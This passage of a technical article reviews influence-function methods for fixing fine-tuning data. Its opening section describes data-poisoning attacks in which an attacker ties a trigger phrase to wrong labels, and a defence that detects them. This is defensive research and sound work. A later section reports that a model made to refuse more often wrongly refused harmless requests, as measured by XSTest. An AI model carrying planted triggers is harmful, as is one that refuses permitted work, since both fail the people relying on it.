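Deleting influential examples is easiest to justify when someone has planted them. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) describes a defence for fine-tuning data in which an attacker has tied a harmless-looking phrase to a wrong label. The defence computes each training example's average influence on a set of test texts, inverts the sentiment of those texts, and computes the influence again. An ordinary example's influence should change sign when the sentiment is inverted, but a planted example's influence should stay strong and keep its sign because it works through the phrase, which is still there.

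The first version used one crude inversion, which put "Sorry, NOT" in front of each text. It flagged 653 examples, of which only 23 (3.5%) were planted. This may be because classifiers often ignore an inserted negation, as Karanam and Bhargav found. If so, the influence of ordinary examples wouldn't reverse either.

Li then combined six inversions of three kinds, such as swapping in antonyms, turning statements into questions and reordering clauses. In a set of 1,000 SST-2 examples, about 33 of them planted, Li flagged those whose influence varied most across the inversions. This caught every planted example with 66% precision. Flagging only examples that looked suspicious under several kinds of inversion caught 91% of the planted ones with no false alarms. After Li deleted 50 flagged examples and retrained, the share of positive predictions returned to that of a clean model. The 1,000 examples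 with the highest loss included no planted ones, so deleting them would not have helped.

These results are promising but need to be repeated on more data. The original idea was to look for influence that stays the same between inversions, but the variance rule looks for influence that changes, so it isn't clear why the method works. For the first version, Li also chose the test texts that contained the most planted phrases, which a real defender wouldn't know.

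### Changing weights and rewriting examples

Reducing an example's weight is a gentler option than deleting it. In *CLIF*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this on models that first judge aspects of a restaurant review, such as food and service, and then predict its star rating from those judgements. Their main dataset was *CEBaB* (2022), which contains pairs of reviews edited to differ in only one aspect. They gave 100 of the 1,755 training reviews wrong labels, which lowered the BERT version's accuracy from 71.3% to 68.8%. Setting those reviews' weights to zero restored it to 71.3%. They found the same pattern with larger models and with Yelp reviews.

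Sun and colleagues credit influence functions with the recovery, but the 100 reviews were the ones they had corrupted themselves, so they didn't need the scores to find them. In a more informative test, they changed the labels of the three most harmful training reviews in each of the two datasets, which reduced the harm by 5% to 33%. All six reviews were still harmful afterwards, so wrong labels were probably not their main problem.

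*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same training examples. The researchers fine-tuned four generative models and used influence scores to choose the 2.5% of training examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers, but not their questions, changed the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

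The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark, rewriting the answers of the most supportive examples as refusals raised the score from 0.79 to 0.88, while the same change to random examples left it at about 0.80. But the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25, a side effect that measuring only the target behaviour would have missed.

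A classifier's answer is a label, so rewriting the answer means relabelling the example, and a false label on a clear text teaches the model something untrue. The developer can instead rewrite the text and label the new version correctly. If favourable reviews containing "handsome" drive the error on the suspense drama, the developer could add negative counterparts such as "handsome but lifeless". The evidence from generative models makes this worth trying, but it doesn't show that choosing the reviews by influence would work better than writing counterparts for random reviews that contain the word.

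### Training further on helpful examples

It's also possible to leave the training data alone and give the finished model a few extra training steps. Guo and colleagues did this with their BERT model for natural language inference:

1. Draw 10 labelled validation examples, called anchors, from the kind of text that causes trouble.
2. Find 10 training examples that most reduce the loss on the anchors' correct labels. If the model misclassifies an anchor, these are the opposing examples for its prediction.
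3. Take one gradient step on those 10 examples, with a learning rate of 0.0001.
4. Repeat with new anchors, for 10 rounds in total.

The model had been trained on MNLI, and the anchors came from HANS. Training on helpful examples raised accuracy on HANS by more than 5.8 points on average over three runs. Training on random MNLI pairs helped less, and training on harmful ones made the model worse. Helpful examples also beat training directly on the anchors by about 2.5 points, which is the most important comparison because the method needs the anchors' labels anyway.

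Guo and colleagues justify the extra steps as an approximation to retraining with more weight on the helpful examples. A closer approximation would multiply each gradient by the inverse Hessian, which an ordinary training step leaves out. The method selects examples with the full influence formula but then updates the model with ordinary training steps, whose effect gradient similarity estimates. Selecting the examples by gradient similarity might work just as well and would take less computation.

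Part of the gain may simply come from the labels of the helpful pairs. Most of the model's errors on HANS are wrong "entailment" answers, so the helpful pairs are probably labeled something other than "entailment", and any batch of such pairs would make the model predict "entailment" less often. A comparison with random pairs that have the same labels as the helpful ones would test this.

On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, the loss fell but accuracy didn't improve. The model assigned lower probability to its wrong answers but still gave them. Influence scores estimate changes in loss, so the correction succeeded by that measure, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the labels.

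The helpful examples can also come from data the model has never seen. Choosing them from HANS's own training set raised accuracy by more than 5.9 points, 2.8 points more than the anchors did. For ANLI, a harder inference set, the gain was 2.7 points, 1.7 points more than with the anchors.

The method did little to improve accuracy on Amazon-WILDS, a set of product reviews whose test data differ from the training data. Using 50 anchors per round, Guo and colleagues found that training on helpful examples hardly changed accuracy, though training on harmful ones still lowered it. Training on the anchors themselves also had little effect, so the researchers suspect that the anchors didn't represent the test reviews well.

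Representative anchors are easy to find in HANS because all its pairs come from a small number of templates. This also makes HANS a lenient test of overfitting, since the test pairs were new but shared their templates with the anchors. Testing on templates kept out of the anchor set would show whether the model had learned something more general about word order.

### A checklist for making corrections

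1. Before computing any scores, split the known errors in half. Use one half as queries and don't look at the other until the end. Split by film, template or author where possible, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides.
2. Hide the labels of the influential examples and ask two people to label them afresh. Change a label only if both disagree with it. If they disagree with each other, the text is probably hard, and its label should stay.
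3. Count how many of the examples marked for deletion contain a negation or a contrast, and compare that with their share of the training set. If they are over-represented, keep the correct ones and add more like them.
4. Prefer correcting a label to deleting the example. Save deletion for planted examples and texts that nobody can label.
5. Make the same change to an equal number of random examples with the same labels. For extra training steps, also try training on the queries themselves.
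6. After editing the data, fine-tune again from the pretrained encoder with several seeds. Keep the original data and a record of every edit, so that a bad correction is easy to undo.
7. Run the held-out test once, on the unopened half of the errors and on an ordinary test set. Add pairs of texts that differ in one respect, like those in *CEBaB*, to see whether a fix for one feature has disturbed another. If the queries improve and the unopened errors don't, the correction has overfitted to the queries, and the original model is the better one to keep.
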